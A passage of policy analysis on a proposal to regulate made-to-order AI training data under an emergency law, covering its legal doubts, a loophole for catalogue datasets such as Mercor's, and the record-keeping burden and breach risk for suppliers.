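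The legal basis is also disputable. The emergency law that Dagher wants to use does not let the president regulate "informational materials", and a ban on selling text could conflict with the First Amendment. So Dagher proposes regulating the service of making data to order instead of the data itself. This leaves a gap for ready-made datasets of the kind Mercor sells to several customers, which are neither made to one customer's specification nor free to download. If the rule left them out, a listed developer that could not order 1,000 accounting tasks might buy 1,000 similar ones from a catalogue.

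For American developers, the main drawback could be the records that suppliers would have to keep. A large supplier would need a file on each customer explaining what every order was meant to train. If the explanations were detailed enough to be useful in making the data, a breach like the one at Mercor would expose many developers' plans at once. Developers would therefore have good reason to keep their answers as vague as the regulator allowed.
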